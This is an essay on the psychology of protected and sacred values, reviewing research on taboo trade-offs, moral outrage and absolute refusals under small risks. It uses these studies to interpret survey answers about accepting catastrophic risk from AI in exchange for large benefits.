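# Protected values and the public's refusal to trade human survival for technological benefits

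## What does it mean to refuse a trade-off?

A protected value is one that its holder thinks nobody should give up for any amount of another good. Psychologists have studied such values since the 1990s, mostly by asking about forests, endangered species and human lives. Similar refusals to trade now turn up in surveys about artificial intelligence. Suppose a new technology would add 20 years to everyone's life but carried a 1% chance of killing everyone. Some people would accept, some would want better odds, and some would say that nobody should ever make such a bargain. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey that posed a similar choice to 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. That half could include both people who wanted better odds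 and people who would refuse at any odds, and much of what one can conclude from the figure depends on how many were of each kind.

### Protected values, sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

A trade-off is a choice to accept less of one good to get more of another. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Sloman gives the example of a house buyer deciding how much longer a commute to put up with for each extra foot of floor space. The question takes some thought, but it offends nobody, and most buyers have a rough answer, which economists call a rate of substitution. Standard theories of decision assume that such a rate exists between any two things a person cares about, so a large enough gain in one can always make up for a loss in the other.

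People with a protected value believe that no benefit could justify sacrificing it. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of the many people who think that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting even the smallest patch of old-growth forest. In economists' terms, their rate of substitution is infinite. In the usual test, as Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe it in *Attending to Moral Values*, respondents read about an action such as felling the forest and then say that they do not oppose it, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Only people who give the last answer count as holding a protected value. Someone who would accept the loss of the forest in return for a cure for cancer does not hold one, even though they care about the forest a great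 deal.

The term "protected values" comes from the psychologists Baron and Spranca, who proposed in *Protected Values* (1997) that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about their consequences. The two can lead to different choices. Someone who cares only about how much forest remains standing should be willing to fell one forest to save ten, but someone who follows a rule against felling forests may refuse, even though the ten are then lost.

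Sacred values are closely related to protected values but are defined in terms of a community. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently significant, so that its members will not compare it with ordinary goods, let alone exchange it for them. For example, citizens may vote carelessly or not at all, but may not sell their votes, even at a price that suits both buyer and seller. Similarly, many people who admire kidney donors would be appalled by a market in kidneys. The two terms overlap heavily and many researchers use them side by side, but one person's answer to a question is enough to establish a protected value, whereas a sacred value needs a community that upholds it.

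Tetlock and his co-workers sort trade-offs by whether the values on each side are sacred or ordinary. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary value against another, as when someone pays for food or for a cleaner. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. For example, a hospital director might weigh a million-dollar liver transplant for a five-year-old boy against better equipment and higher salaries. In a tragic trade-off, both values are sacred, as when the director has only one liver and must choose between two dying boys.

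It is not clear whether the offer of 20 extra years is a taboo trade-off or a tragic one. If the benefit were a company's profits, weighing it against everyone's survival would be taboo. But the benefit here is also life, and for someone who is dying now, the extra years may mean seeing a child grow up. Described that way, the choice looks closer to a tragic one. The description matters because, as Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone has recast it as routine or tragic.

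### Absolute protection when the loss is only a risk

Felling a forest is certain to destroy it, whereas the technology in the offer would most likely kill nobody. A rule against destroying something does not settle whether to accept a small chance of destroying it. The strictest way to apply absolute protection to risk is to reject any chance of the loss, however small, no matter how large the benefit.

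The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson gives the idea a more exact setting. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, considers three outcomes: B, the world as it is; A, a better world; and C, a catastrophe. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, includes an axiom called continuity. It states that there is some probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which a rational person is indifferent between keeping B and taking a gamble that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. In symbols:

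B ~ [A, p, C]

Someone who protects absolutely against C denies that any such p exists. They turn down the gamble whether the chance of the better world is 99% or 99.9999999%.

A person can deny continuity in a modest way or an extreme one. In Stefánsson's main example, A is barely better than B, perhaps because one person lives one happy minute longer. Many people would not risk humanity's future for that minute at any odds, and Stefánsson takes this modest refusal seriously. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to hold that no improvement could justify any chance of catastrophe, but absolute protection amounts to this stronger view. Someone who rejects the gamble for a minute of life can still accept one for 20 more years of life for everyone if the odds are good enough.

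The risks people take every day are limited evidence against such a rule. A common objection is that nobody lives by it, because people who drop a £5 note will cross back over the road to pick it up, and so accept a tiny chance of death for a tiny gain. But they may not think of the danger, and the fact that people take such risks does not prove that it would be irrational to decline them. Survey answers are also stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose, and people may act differently. Baron and Leshner point out that people who discover they have acted against one of their values may regret the act and keep the value.

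A more serious difficulty is that an absolute rule has to treat small probabilities somehow, and each way of doing so has a cost. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three:

- **Zero tolerance.** Any chance of the forbidden outcome rules an action out. But almost every action has some minute chance of almost any result, so the rule threatens to forbid nearly everything. A government that applied it to extinction could hardly license a virology laboratory, and closing the laboratory might add to the danger from the next natural pandemic.
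- **Certainty only.** The rule applies when the outcome is sure to follow. Since almost nothing is sure, it almost never applies.
- **A threshold.** The rule applies above some level of risk, say 1%. Then two technologies that each carry an independent 0.9% risk are both permissible taken singly, while the pair, at about 1.8%, is not.

Zero tolerance is the literal meaning of "never, at any risk". Few people who say those words have had to choose among the three.

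### Four things a "no" can mean

Suppose now that someone has refused the offer at 1%, and that the risk then falls to one in a billion, which is ten million times smaller. Whether they change their answer depends on which of these they meant:

1. No probability above zero is acceptable.
2. The price is finite, but higher than the offer.
3. The objection is to the act, or to who decides.
4. The question itself is one the person rejects.

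A person who accepts no probability of human extinction above zero would refuse the technology even at a risk of one in a billion. They would also refuse if the technology added a thousand years to people's lives instead of 20.

Someone who would accept the trade at a low enough risk will usually switch to yes when the risk falls from 1% to one in a billion, though not always. If they weigh gains and losses by their probabilities, they refuse the 1% offer when everyone's death seems to them more than 99 times as bad as the extra years seem good. To refuse at one in a billion, they would have to think it roughly a billion times as bad, which is possible if they count all the generations who would otherwise have lived. So a second refusal, at one in a billion, doesn't prove that a person holds an absolute value, because they may still accept the trade at an even lower risk.

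People also call a trade-off unacceptable when they would accept it on good enough terms. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, whose possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several wild species. Respondents ticked "acceptable if the probability of harm is low enough" in 65% of cases and "acceptable only if there is no harm" in 19%. But even when they had given this kind of absolute answer, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in 10 million. When the chance of harm was one in 10, they approved it less than 8% of the time.

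People may also object to the act itself, whatever the size of the risk. Baron and Leshner note that people with a protected value for forests say one should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would have no effect on the company or on anyone else. Lim and Baron, who compared students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, used agreement with a similar statement about investments as a sign that people care about their own part in a wrong. Someone who thinks this way about extinction may hold that nobody should build a machine that could kill everyone. That person can refuse a one-in-a-billion risk from the machine and still feel no duty to pay to remove an equal risk from asteroids.

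If people object to who makes the decision, they might tolerate a gamble after a referendum but be outraged if a company's board chose the same gamble privately. Distrust can also make people doubt the stated probabilities. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and a person who does not trust a company has little reason to believe its figure of one in a billion. Baron and Leshner tried to prevent this doubt by telling respondents to suppose that the probabilities came from the most objective source they could imagine. Even so, in 16% of cases people ticked an answer to the effect that one could never be certain of no harm, and in 25% they worried about a slippery slope. People who gave these answers could still accept that a large benefit can outweigh a small risk, but they doubted that the risk would stay small or that people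 would stop at the cases where it did.

That leaves the person who rejects the question. Economists met this reaction when they tried to put a money value on nature by asking people how much compensation they would want for a loss such as that of a nearby reserve. Many replied that no amount would do. According to Iliev and colleagues, they saw the money as a bribe and turned it down on moral grounds. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that the comparison itself can feel wrong. People asked what their children are worth in money find the sum hard to work out, but they also feel that a parent who tried would be failing as a parent. In Fiske and Tetlock's words, "To compare is to destroy." A respondent who takes this view of human survival says "no" even to a risk of one in a billion, with the same irritation, so the answer can't be used to infer a price. Fiske and Tetlock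 also recognise a milder case, in which the comparison is so unfamiliar that people have no idea how to make it. Those respondents might well accept a risk of one in a billion because it sounds like the sort of risk they already live with.

One person's refusal can have several of these meanings at once, so Baron and Leshner let people tick every answer that applied. Most people who refuse only because the risk is too high for the benefit will accept if the survey lowers the risk enough. To tell the remaining refusals apart, a survey would need other questions, such as whether the respondent would accept the same risk from a natural cause or after a vote.

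### Extinction, catastrophe and the lives of others

The imagined technology kills everyone, but the Australian question was about catastrophic risk, a wider term that can include events most people survive. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of expert forecasts, counts any harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, and includes the collapse of democratic norms. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive. Philosophers also use the term "existential catastrophe", which Stefánsson takes from Nick Bostrom. It covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a world with billions of survivors and no prospect of recovery would qualify.

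Survey respondents who refuse a 1% chance of a million deaths would presumably also refuse a 1% chance of everyone's death for the same benefit. But if someone accepts the first risk, that doesn't show whether they would accept the second.

Being willing to accept a risk is also different from having the right to impose it on others. A patient has the right to accept an operation with a 1% chance of death because the life at risk is their own. Nobody could opt out of the technology in the offer, which would endanger even people who had voted against it and children too young to vote. So a respondent might gladly take a 1% risk of their own death for 20 more years and still deny that they, or any government, may take that risk on behalf of eight billion people. Baron and Leshner's wheat question asked respondents to decide as a regulator, for the public, while a question that begins "Would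 you accept…" leaves them free to answer for themselves alone.

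## How do people react when asked to trade something sacred?

People routinely trade one good for another, mostly without noticing. A few trades make them angry, usually at whoever proposed the trade as well as at the trade itself. Psychologists have studied which proposals provoke this anger, what people do afterward, and how rewording a proposal can reduce the anger. Their results help explain why some survey respondents reject the question itself.

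### Why a trade can be normal in one relationship and offensive in another

Fiske and Tetlock argue that whether a trade offends people depends on the kind of relationship it belongs to. In one of their hypothetical cases, a mother offers to nurse her sick child if the child signs a contract to pay her $30 an hour, with interest, on turning 21. Nobody would object if a hired nurse asked for the same rate. Fiske and Tetlock describe four kinds of relationship, and people can make different sorts of comparison in each.

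In what they call communal sharing, as in a close family, people give what others need and keep no accounts. They distinguish only between those who belong and those who don't. Authority ranking covers armies and other hierarchies, where people know who comes before whom but not by how much. A recruit can't offer to salute in exchange for the sergeant not yelling. Under equality matching, people take turns and return favours, keeping the balance by adding and subtracting. One example is a car pool of four drivers. A fifth person asks to join but proposes to drive every eighth time instead of every fifth because she owns a Mercedes. The others could work out what a ride in a better car is worth, as they presumably did when they bought their own cars, but in a car pool the request seems selfish. Market pricing, the fourth kind, is the only one in which people compare any mixture of goods by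 price.

A choice within one kind of relationship can be very painful and still make sense to everyone. Fiske and Tetlock expect outrage when someone applies the rules of one kind of relationship to another, most of all when someone applies market prices to communal relationships. Applying communal rules to a market seldom upsets anyone. Most people would think a shopkeeper kind for giving food to a hungry customer, even though doing so ignores the rules of the market.

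These boundaries vary by culture. Many societies have built solid marriages on rank, balanced exchange or even price. People argue about new things by analogy with things they already know, and they may disagree about which analogy fits. Fiske and Tetlock list national defence, police protection and clean air among the goods that a community can share without keeping accounts. Everyone's survival seems to belong on that list. If it does, a firm that offered to pay for the right to endanger it would offend people for much the same reason as the mother with her contract.

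People also avoid such comparisons when they can, even if it sometimes means paying more. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. Their respondents chose expensive, high-quality goods over cheaper ones that appealed to them equally, searched less for low prices and were less willing to haggle. By not asking about the price, people avoided weighing money against love or grief, and so had no cause for outrage.

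### Moral outrage and moral cleansing

Fiske and Tetlock offered their theory mostly as hypotheses, with some pilot data. Tetlock and colleagues tested it more fully in five experiments. For the first, they recruited 127 undergraduates between 1991 and 1994 from campus political groups that ranged from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine exchanges of money for things Americans could not legally buy. These included adoption rights for orphans, the right to a jury trial, and a substitute to serve one's prison sentence.

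The researchers define moral outrage as a mixture of harsh judgments about someone's character, anger and a wish to punish. On scales from 1 to 7, students rated how angry and upset an exchange made them, whether a person who would permit it was cruel, irrational or crazy, and whether they would want to end a conversation about it. They also rated how they would react to a member of the student government who refused to oppose funding for a campus group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling orphans. This question was meant to measure anger at people who fail to punish others. The combined score averaged 4.48 for the forbidden exchanges and 2.68 for the routine ones.

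Reactions varied widely with politics, even among students at the same university. The forbidden exchanges outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly annoyed libertarians, who think consenting adults should be free to make their own deals. Socialists disliked even the routine purchases more than the other groups did, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. These differences are what one would expect if a political ideology is partly a view about what money should be able to buy. Their size is uncertain, though, because only 12 of the students counted as libertarians and 14 as socialists.

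Researchers use the term "moral cleansing" for what people do to reaffirm their values after having a forbidden thought. To measure it, Tetlock and colleagues asked students how willing they were to volunteer for a campaign against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. They asked half the students before they judged the list of exchanges and half afterwards. Liberals asked afterwards were more willing to volunteer, with an average answer of 5.68, against 4.35 for those asked first. For conservatives, the averages were 5.46 and 4.48. Simply thinking about the exchanges, without buying or selling anything, seems to have been enough to produce this effect. The order made no difference to the libertarians, who thought the sale of adoption rights a good idea, or to the socialists, who were eager to volunteer either way.

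The students may have offered to volunteer for reasons other than feeling contaminated. Tetlock and colleagues admit that a student who has just read a list of nine such exchanges may conclude that the threat is real and that the campaign needs help. The study also measured only what students said they would do, and it is easy to offer help on a questionnaire.

### The hospital director who took too long

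In the second experiment, participants read that the hospital director, Robert, had to weigh the life of a boy called Johnny against either a million dollars or another boy's life. The researchers also varied whether Robert saved Johnny, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. Each of the 228 participants read one of the eight resulting stories. They then rated the decision on scales such as wise to foolish and moral to immoral, and said how fair it seemed and how much it disgusted them. The table gives the average outrage at Robert, on a scale from 1 to 7.

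| What Robert weighs | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation made participants angrier with Robert when he was choosing between a child's life and money, but less angry when he was choosing between two children's lives, whichever boy he saved. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants saw slow deliberation over two lives as a mark of respect for both, but saw hesitation between a life and money as a sign that Robert was morally suspect.

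Some of the anger in the money stories concerns the result. Robert scores 5.71, the highest figure in the experiment, when he thinks for a long time and then spends the million on the hospital. Part of that may be ordinary anger at a death he could have prevented, whereas in the story about two boys, one of them lives whatever he does. But the result can't explain the gap between the two stories in which he saves Johnny. He scores 1.51, the lowest figure, when he decides at once, and about 3.4 when he agonises first. It is less clear what people held against him when he agonised, because the slow decisions were always difficult ones too. They may have minded the time he took, or only the doubt he felt.

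Participants also said whether Robert should lose his job, whether he deserved punishment and whether they would end a friendship with him. They were harshest when he had deliberated at length and chosen the money. The measure of cleansing this time was willingness to help an organ donation campaign, which averaged 4.88 after the stories about money and 4.06 after the stories about two boys. Within the money stories, it was 5.33 when Robert had struggled and 4.46 when he hadn't. It stayed close to its maximum even when he had struggled and then saved Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that people could hardly be furious with a man who had done the right thing, but felt it had been a close call and that the next decision might go the other way.

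Someone answering a survey about acceptable risk is in a position rather like Robert's. To give an honest figure for the chance of mass death they would accept in return for, say, cheaper energy, they have to think about the comparison at length, and other people may think worse of them for doing so. They can avoid this by quickly answering "never", which may be one reason a respondent would refuse a trade without having worked out what terms they would accept. This is a conjecture, because the experiment tested how people judge a decision-maker, not how they answer questionnaires.

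In another experiment, 330 participants played insurance agents and set a premium for a house in an area with a high fire risk. Some then learned that most people in such areas were Black. Among these, participants with liberal views on race cut their premium by an average of $190, and the others by $22. These liberals also showed more interest in attending a rally for racial equality or an African American art show than liberals who had heard nothing about race. The researchers had expected the urge to cleanse to be strongest in people who had not yet had a chance to correct their premium, but having that chance first made no difference. In the last experiment, Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject what-if stories about the Bible, and just considering the stories led them to moral cleansing.

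*Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, by Hanselmann and Tanner, reports two later experiments relevant to the contrast between taboo and tragic choices, although they did not repeat the hospital study. Participants rated how difficult they found different types of trade-off and how bad they felt about them, and the two ratings followed different patterns. A choice that involves a sacred value can be upsetting but easy, because a person who has ruled out the trade has nothing left to weigh. That fits how people approved of the version of Robert who saved Johnny without hesitating.

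Companies can meet a similar reaction in court. The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave nearly 500 adults who were eligible for jury service cases about a car maker that had left a danger in place because the repair would cost too much. In some versions, the company had first carried out a cost-benefit analysis that put a money value on each life lost. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more heavily when it had done the analysis. Companies that had put a higher value on life also faced larger awards, which is the opposite of what one would want. Viscusi attributes this to jurors taking the company's own figure as a starting point and going up from there.

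The jurors may have blamed the company for knowing that people would die, rather than for doing the calculation. The calculation is evidence of that knowledge, and courts generally treat knowing about a danger as a reason for blame. Either way, a firm that expects such verdicts has a motive not to write its calculations down, even though regulators and the public might be better off if it did.

### What happens when someone adds money to a peace deal

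Few of the people who read about Johnny had anything at stake in the decision. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* contrasts the usual studies of American college student volunteers with random surveys of people involved in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. For one such project, *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

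All the participants opposed compromise on the issue they read about, but some ruled it out however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% took this position on giving up any part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% took it on both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes, and roughly 80% of the refugees took it on the right of return. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists, and by the usual test they hold a protected value.

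In each experiment, a third of the participants, chosen at random, read a deal with no added benefit. In one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank under a treaty that would create a Palestinian state beside a Jewish one. Another third read the same deal with a benefit added. In the settlers' deal, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. For students who read about giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, one possible benefit was that Israel would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years.

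The added benefit made the settlers and students who were not absolutists less angry and less inclined to support violent opposition to the deal. It made the absolutists, including those among the refugees, angrier and more supportive of violence, which suggests that they were not holding out for a better offer.

A second deal for settlers promised peace and prosperity instead of money, with Israelis living free from the threat of war or terrorism. Absolutists still reacted worse to it than to the deal with no added benefit, so the crudeness of a cash offer can't have been the only reason for their reaction. A benefit that includes people's safety can provoke the same reaction when someone offers it in exchange for giving up a sacred claim.

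The last third of the participants read the bare deal plus a symbolic concession from the other side. Settlers, for example, read that Palestinians would give up their own sacred claim to a right of return. Israel would take in no refugees under the bare deal anyway, so the concession changed nothing in practice. It still reduced anger or disgust among the absolutists in all three groups. Among the settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three quarters. Among the refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by almost half. For the students, Ginges and colleagues report only a drop in anger and disgust.

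Participants did not seem to think the deals with symbolic concessions were more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the outcome probably doesn't explain the change. Interviews with leaders also suggest that symbolic concessions matter. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that negotiation over the right of return could follow once Israel had apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948.

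An absolutist who is less angry about a deal and no longer cheers for bombers might still vote against it. Practical benefits also seem to matter a good deal to the wider population. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports a survey of representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about 256 possible deals, 55 of which both groups preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals would improve daily life, for instance through freedom of movement and the release of prisoners, although the common ground also included recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These results limit how widely the earlier finding applies but do not refute it, since settlers, refugees and Hamas supporters are not typical of the two publics, and people who value a whole package may not see it as a bribe. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent summary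 of research on committed fighters, repeats the warning that trying to buy off devoted opponents could backfire, but limits it to the most committed.

Brain scans have added little so far. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) scanned 32 adults as they read statements about everything from soft drinks to killing, then offered them up to $100 to sign the opposite of what they believed. Statements whose opposites people refused to sign had produced more activity in regions that other studies link to moral judgment and the recall of rules. But signing was not binding, and a refusal at $100 may only mean the price was too low. Later results conflict for part of the frontal lobe, where activity was higher for sacred values in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* and lower in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred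 values*.

### How a new description can make the trade acceptable

Hospitals and governments have to set budgets, and some of what they decide not to buy would have saved lives. In a 2003 article excerpted in Then Do Better's *Taboo Cognition, Tetlock*, the psychologist Tetlock observes that limited resources sometimes force a society to put at least an implicit price on life, justice or endangered species, even though many of its members insist that these things have no price. People often cope by describing the trade in other words.

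How people judge Robert's decision about the million dollars depends on what he says the money would otherwise buy, even though the hospital's finances may be exactly the same either way. If he talks about equipment and salaries, he is weighing a child's life against money, and people think worse of him the longer he deliberates. If he says the million would pay for operations on ten other children, there are lives on both sides. People then see the choice as tragic and give him credit for thinking hard about it.

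Researchers have tested this kind of redescription on markets in human organs. According to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90% of people surveyed opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Iliev and colleagues describe a study in which the experimenter told firm opponents of organ markets that sales would go ahead only where they saved lives that would otherwise be lost, that poor patients would get financial help with transplants, and that there would be safeguards against poor people selling organs out of need. Afterward, 40% of those who had treated the matter as sacred changed their minds.

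However, the experimenter had changed the proposal as well as its description. The new version included help for the poor, which gave anyone who had opposed organ sales because they exploit poor people a good reason to reconsider. The 40% probably includes some people who responded to the better policy and some who responded to the better wording, and the result doesn't show how many were in each group.

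Vague language can also make such trades more acceptable. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes the tactic of talking about "costs and benefits" and "analysis" instead of sacred values and money, which seems to hide what makes the exchange offensive. The mock jurors who punished companies for cost-benefit analysis had seen the figures, whereas people who hear only that an agency has weighed the costs and benefits can avoid thinking about the price of a life. Fiske and Tetlock expect officials to learn this. They list ways decision-makers avoid blame for taboo trade-offs, such as obscuring them, passing responsibility to others and delaying the decision, and suggest that honest and open reasoning is likely to be a politician's worst strategy.

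Leaders may also reframe a choice for themselves. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that taboos on particular weapons can lose their hold on individuals when they conflict with other norms, and examines the case of George Marshall, the general who led the American army in the Second World War. A commander can easily follow the taboo if he sees the weapon as a convenience, but if he sees it as a way to keep his soldiers alive, he also has a duty to them, and the taboo is no longer enough to decide the choice.

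Whether people should accept a new description depends on whether it is true. If Robert's million would pay for ten operations, those ten children were at stake from the beginning, and the first description left them out. If the money would go to salaries, he has found a way to make people accept Johnny's death, and their first reaction was more reliable.

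## Are protected values as absolute as people say?

It is easy to tell a researcher that an action is unacceptable no matter how great the benefits, but the same person might answer differently if someone named an actual benefit or cut the chance of harm to almost nothing. Starting in the late 1990s, two groups of psychologists studied this possibility, one around Jonathan Baron at the University of Pennsylvania and the other around Douglas Medin at Northwestern University. Both found that people who say "never" are more flexible than the word implies. The groups disagreed about whether such people care mainly about not doing wrong themselves or about how things turn out.

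### Rules about actions

Baron and Spranca theorize that protected values are rules about actions. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) illustrates this with a rule against irreversibly destroying natural processes, which forbids people to wipe out a species but does not require them to save one that is dying out naturally.

Several predictions follow from this idea. If the wrong lies in the act, the amount of damage should matter little, so destroying one species should seem as bad as destroying a hundred, which psychologists call quantity insensitivity. People's own involvement should matter a great deal, which is called agent relativity. Baron and Spranca measured it with statements such as that people are more obligated to stop their own government from doing something than to stop a foreign one, even if they have equal influence over both.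 People should also think that the rule binds everyone, including those who reject it, and be angry when someone breaks it, as they were in the studies of outrage at forbidden proposals. Finally, because people like to believe that their values do no harm, they should tend to deny that keeping the rule requires any sacrifice.

Baron and Spranca tested these predictions in five studies, reported in *Protected Values*. They asked each participant about several values so that they could compare the ones a person called absolute with the ones the same person would trade, since some people answer every question more fiercely than others. All five properties tended to go with refusal to trade. The pattern also appeared when participants had no way of telling the experimenters which values their answers were about, which is evidence that they weren't just exaggerating to show the experimenters how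 committed they were. The studies gave less support to a further prediction, that people would think it right to overstate protected values in public. Baron reports that in several analyses this belief had little connection with the other properties.

Lim and Baron later asked students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, ranging from exporting toxic waste to poorer countries to spending more on a son's education than on a daughter's. About 55% of the students' answers were absolute refusals. The table compares these refusals with answers from students who opposed an action but would allow it if the benefits were great enough.

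| Statement about the action | Opposed, but would trade | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 50% agree | 36% agree |
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does it | 51% agree | 84% agree |
| People must try to stop it, even if they see no such duty | 58% agree | 83% agree |
| Those who call it necessary are looking after themselves | 60% agree | 85% agree |
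| Thinking about it makes me angry (scale from 1 to 7) | 3.25 | 4.29 |

The first row shows the results for quantity insensitivity. Among students who did not oppose an action at all, 43% thought it worse if twice as many people did it. That share rose among students who opposed the action but not absolutely, and fell among those who ruled it out completely. If a protected value were only a strong feeling, we would expect the share to keep rising. But the insensitivity was only partial, since more than a third of those who ruled an action out completely still thought the number of people doing it mattered.

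### Twenty species or two

A person who follows a rule against causing harm may allow a larger harm to happen. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, found that people often judge a harmful act to be worse than a harmful failure to act, even when the intention and the result are the same. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, asked whether this tendency, called omission bias, is stronger when a protected value is at stake.

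In one of their scenarios, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save all 20, but the change in water level would wipe out 2 other species downstream. Participants say whether they would open the dam, and then give the largest number of downstream species they would accept losing. Someone who simply counts species should accept any number up to 19. A person who stops at 8 scores 8 divided by 20, or 0.4, and in effect treats causing one extinction as being as bad as allowing two and a half. Some people score zero because they would let all 20 species die rather than kill even one by opening the dam.

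In three experiments, Ritov and Baron found more omission bias among people with protected values. Baron and Leshner confirmed the link with 63 people and eight scenarios, but it was modest, with a correlation of −0.35 between the share of a person's values that were protected and their average score (−1 would be a perfect link). When participants first answered, average scores for the different groups and scenarios were between 0.4 and about 0.5, which for the dam would mean accepting the loss of eight to ten species to save 20. Most people therefore gave some weight to both the act and the numbers.

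Ritov and Baron also found that some people who would not destroy a forest for an economic gain would destroy it to prevent an economic loss. This complicates survey questions that combine gains with avoided losses. The Australian question did this, since living 20 years longer sounds like a gain and solving climate change sounds like avoiding a loss.

### Asking people for exceptions

People may say "never" because no exception has occurred to them. Baron and Leshner compare this to agreeing that all apples are red. Someone who says that no benefit is worth the loss of a pristine rainforest may not have considered a cure for malaria. If this is the only reason people say "never", asking them to look for exceptions should weaken their protected values.

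In the first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students. The share who said no benefit could justify the action ranged from 28% (eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins) to 90% (a company dumping its trash in a river). When the interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would make each action acceptable, they found one for about half of their refusals but changed their answers on only 10% of all refusals.

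A later experiment added a comparison group that was not asked to look for exceptions. Among participants asked to look for exceptions to only half of their values, the share of those values they treated as protected fell from 48% to 34%. The share for the other half hardly changed, so considering exceptions to some values did little to change how people saw the rest. Many people also thought of an exception and still said that no benefit could be great enough. They may not have noticed the contradiction, or they may have thought the exception too far-fetched to count.

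In most of the exceptions, people traded like for like, sacrificing some lives to save more lives, or one species to save several. Among people who had started with an absolute refusal, 20 exceptions were of this kind and 9 involved giving up the value for something different. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that the dam and similar scenarios had probably suggested like-for-like trades to participants. Even so, many of these people seem to have been refusing to sell a forest or a species, without having considered giving one up to save others.

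Some refusals remained absolute even when people could qualify them. In another experiment, 50 people could choose milder answers, such as that an action was wrong as a general rule but that exceptions were justified if people were sure enough. They chose that answer in 28% of cases, but in 38% they still said that they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.

Two protected values can also conflict. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief in Africa and the protection of endangered species. When both programmes were protected, participants picked one to cut in 53% of cases, compared with 57% when neither was. They thought it wrong to cut either one in only 7% of the cases with two protected programmes. They were more likely in those cases to claim that such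 choices can always be avoided (23% against 12%), which fits the prediction about denial. But this experiment used a looser definition of a protected value than usual. For example, it included people who only feared a slippery slope, and they may compromise more easily than a true absolutist would.

### Reducing the risk

The most relevant test for surveys about catastrophic technology is whether people still hold to a protected value when the harm is unlikely. Baron and Leshner argue that an absolute value should still apply then, partly because a policy of accepting such risks will eventually cause losses. If officials repeatedly make decisions that each carry a 10% chance of wiping out a species, roughly one decision in ten will do so.

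The table shows how far people followed that logic in the wheat experiment. Each participant judged 12 combinations of a harm and a benefit, at four levels of risk. The table gives the percentage of cases where participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. The right-hand column covers cases where they had said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not acceptable even then.

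| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

People who had given an absolute answer paid attention to the benefit as well as the risk. At the lowest risk, one in 10 million, they approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain, but in only 13% when it had a one in ten chance. Even with a certain benefit and the lowest risk, they withheld approval in more than half of cases. Some of these people may have been absolutists in the full sense, and others may have wanted a still lower risk or a greater benefit.

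The 43% also combines several harms, the mildest being a stomach ache for one in every million people who ate the wheat. Participants gave absolute answers in 11% of cases with that harm, 29% of cases where one eater in a million would die, and 33% of cases where several wild species would become extinct. People would presumably give up a rule against causing stomach aches more easily than a rule against killing, but Baron and Leshner do not report approval for each harm separately.

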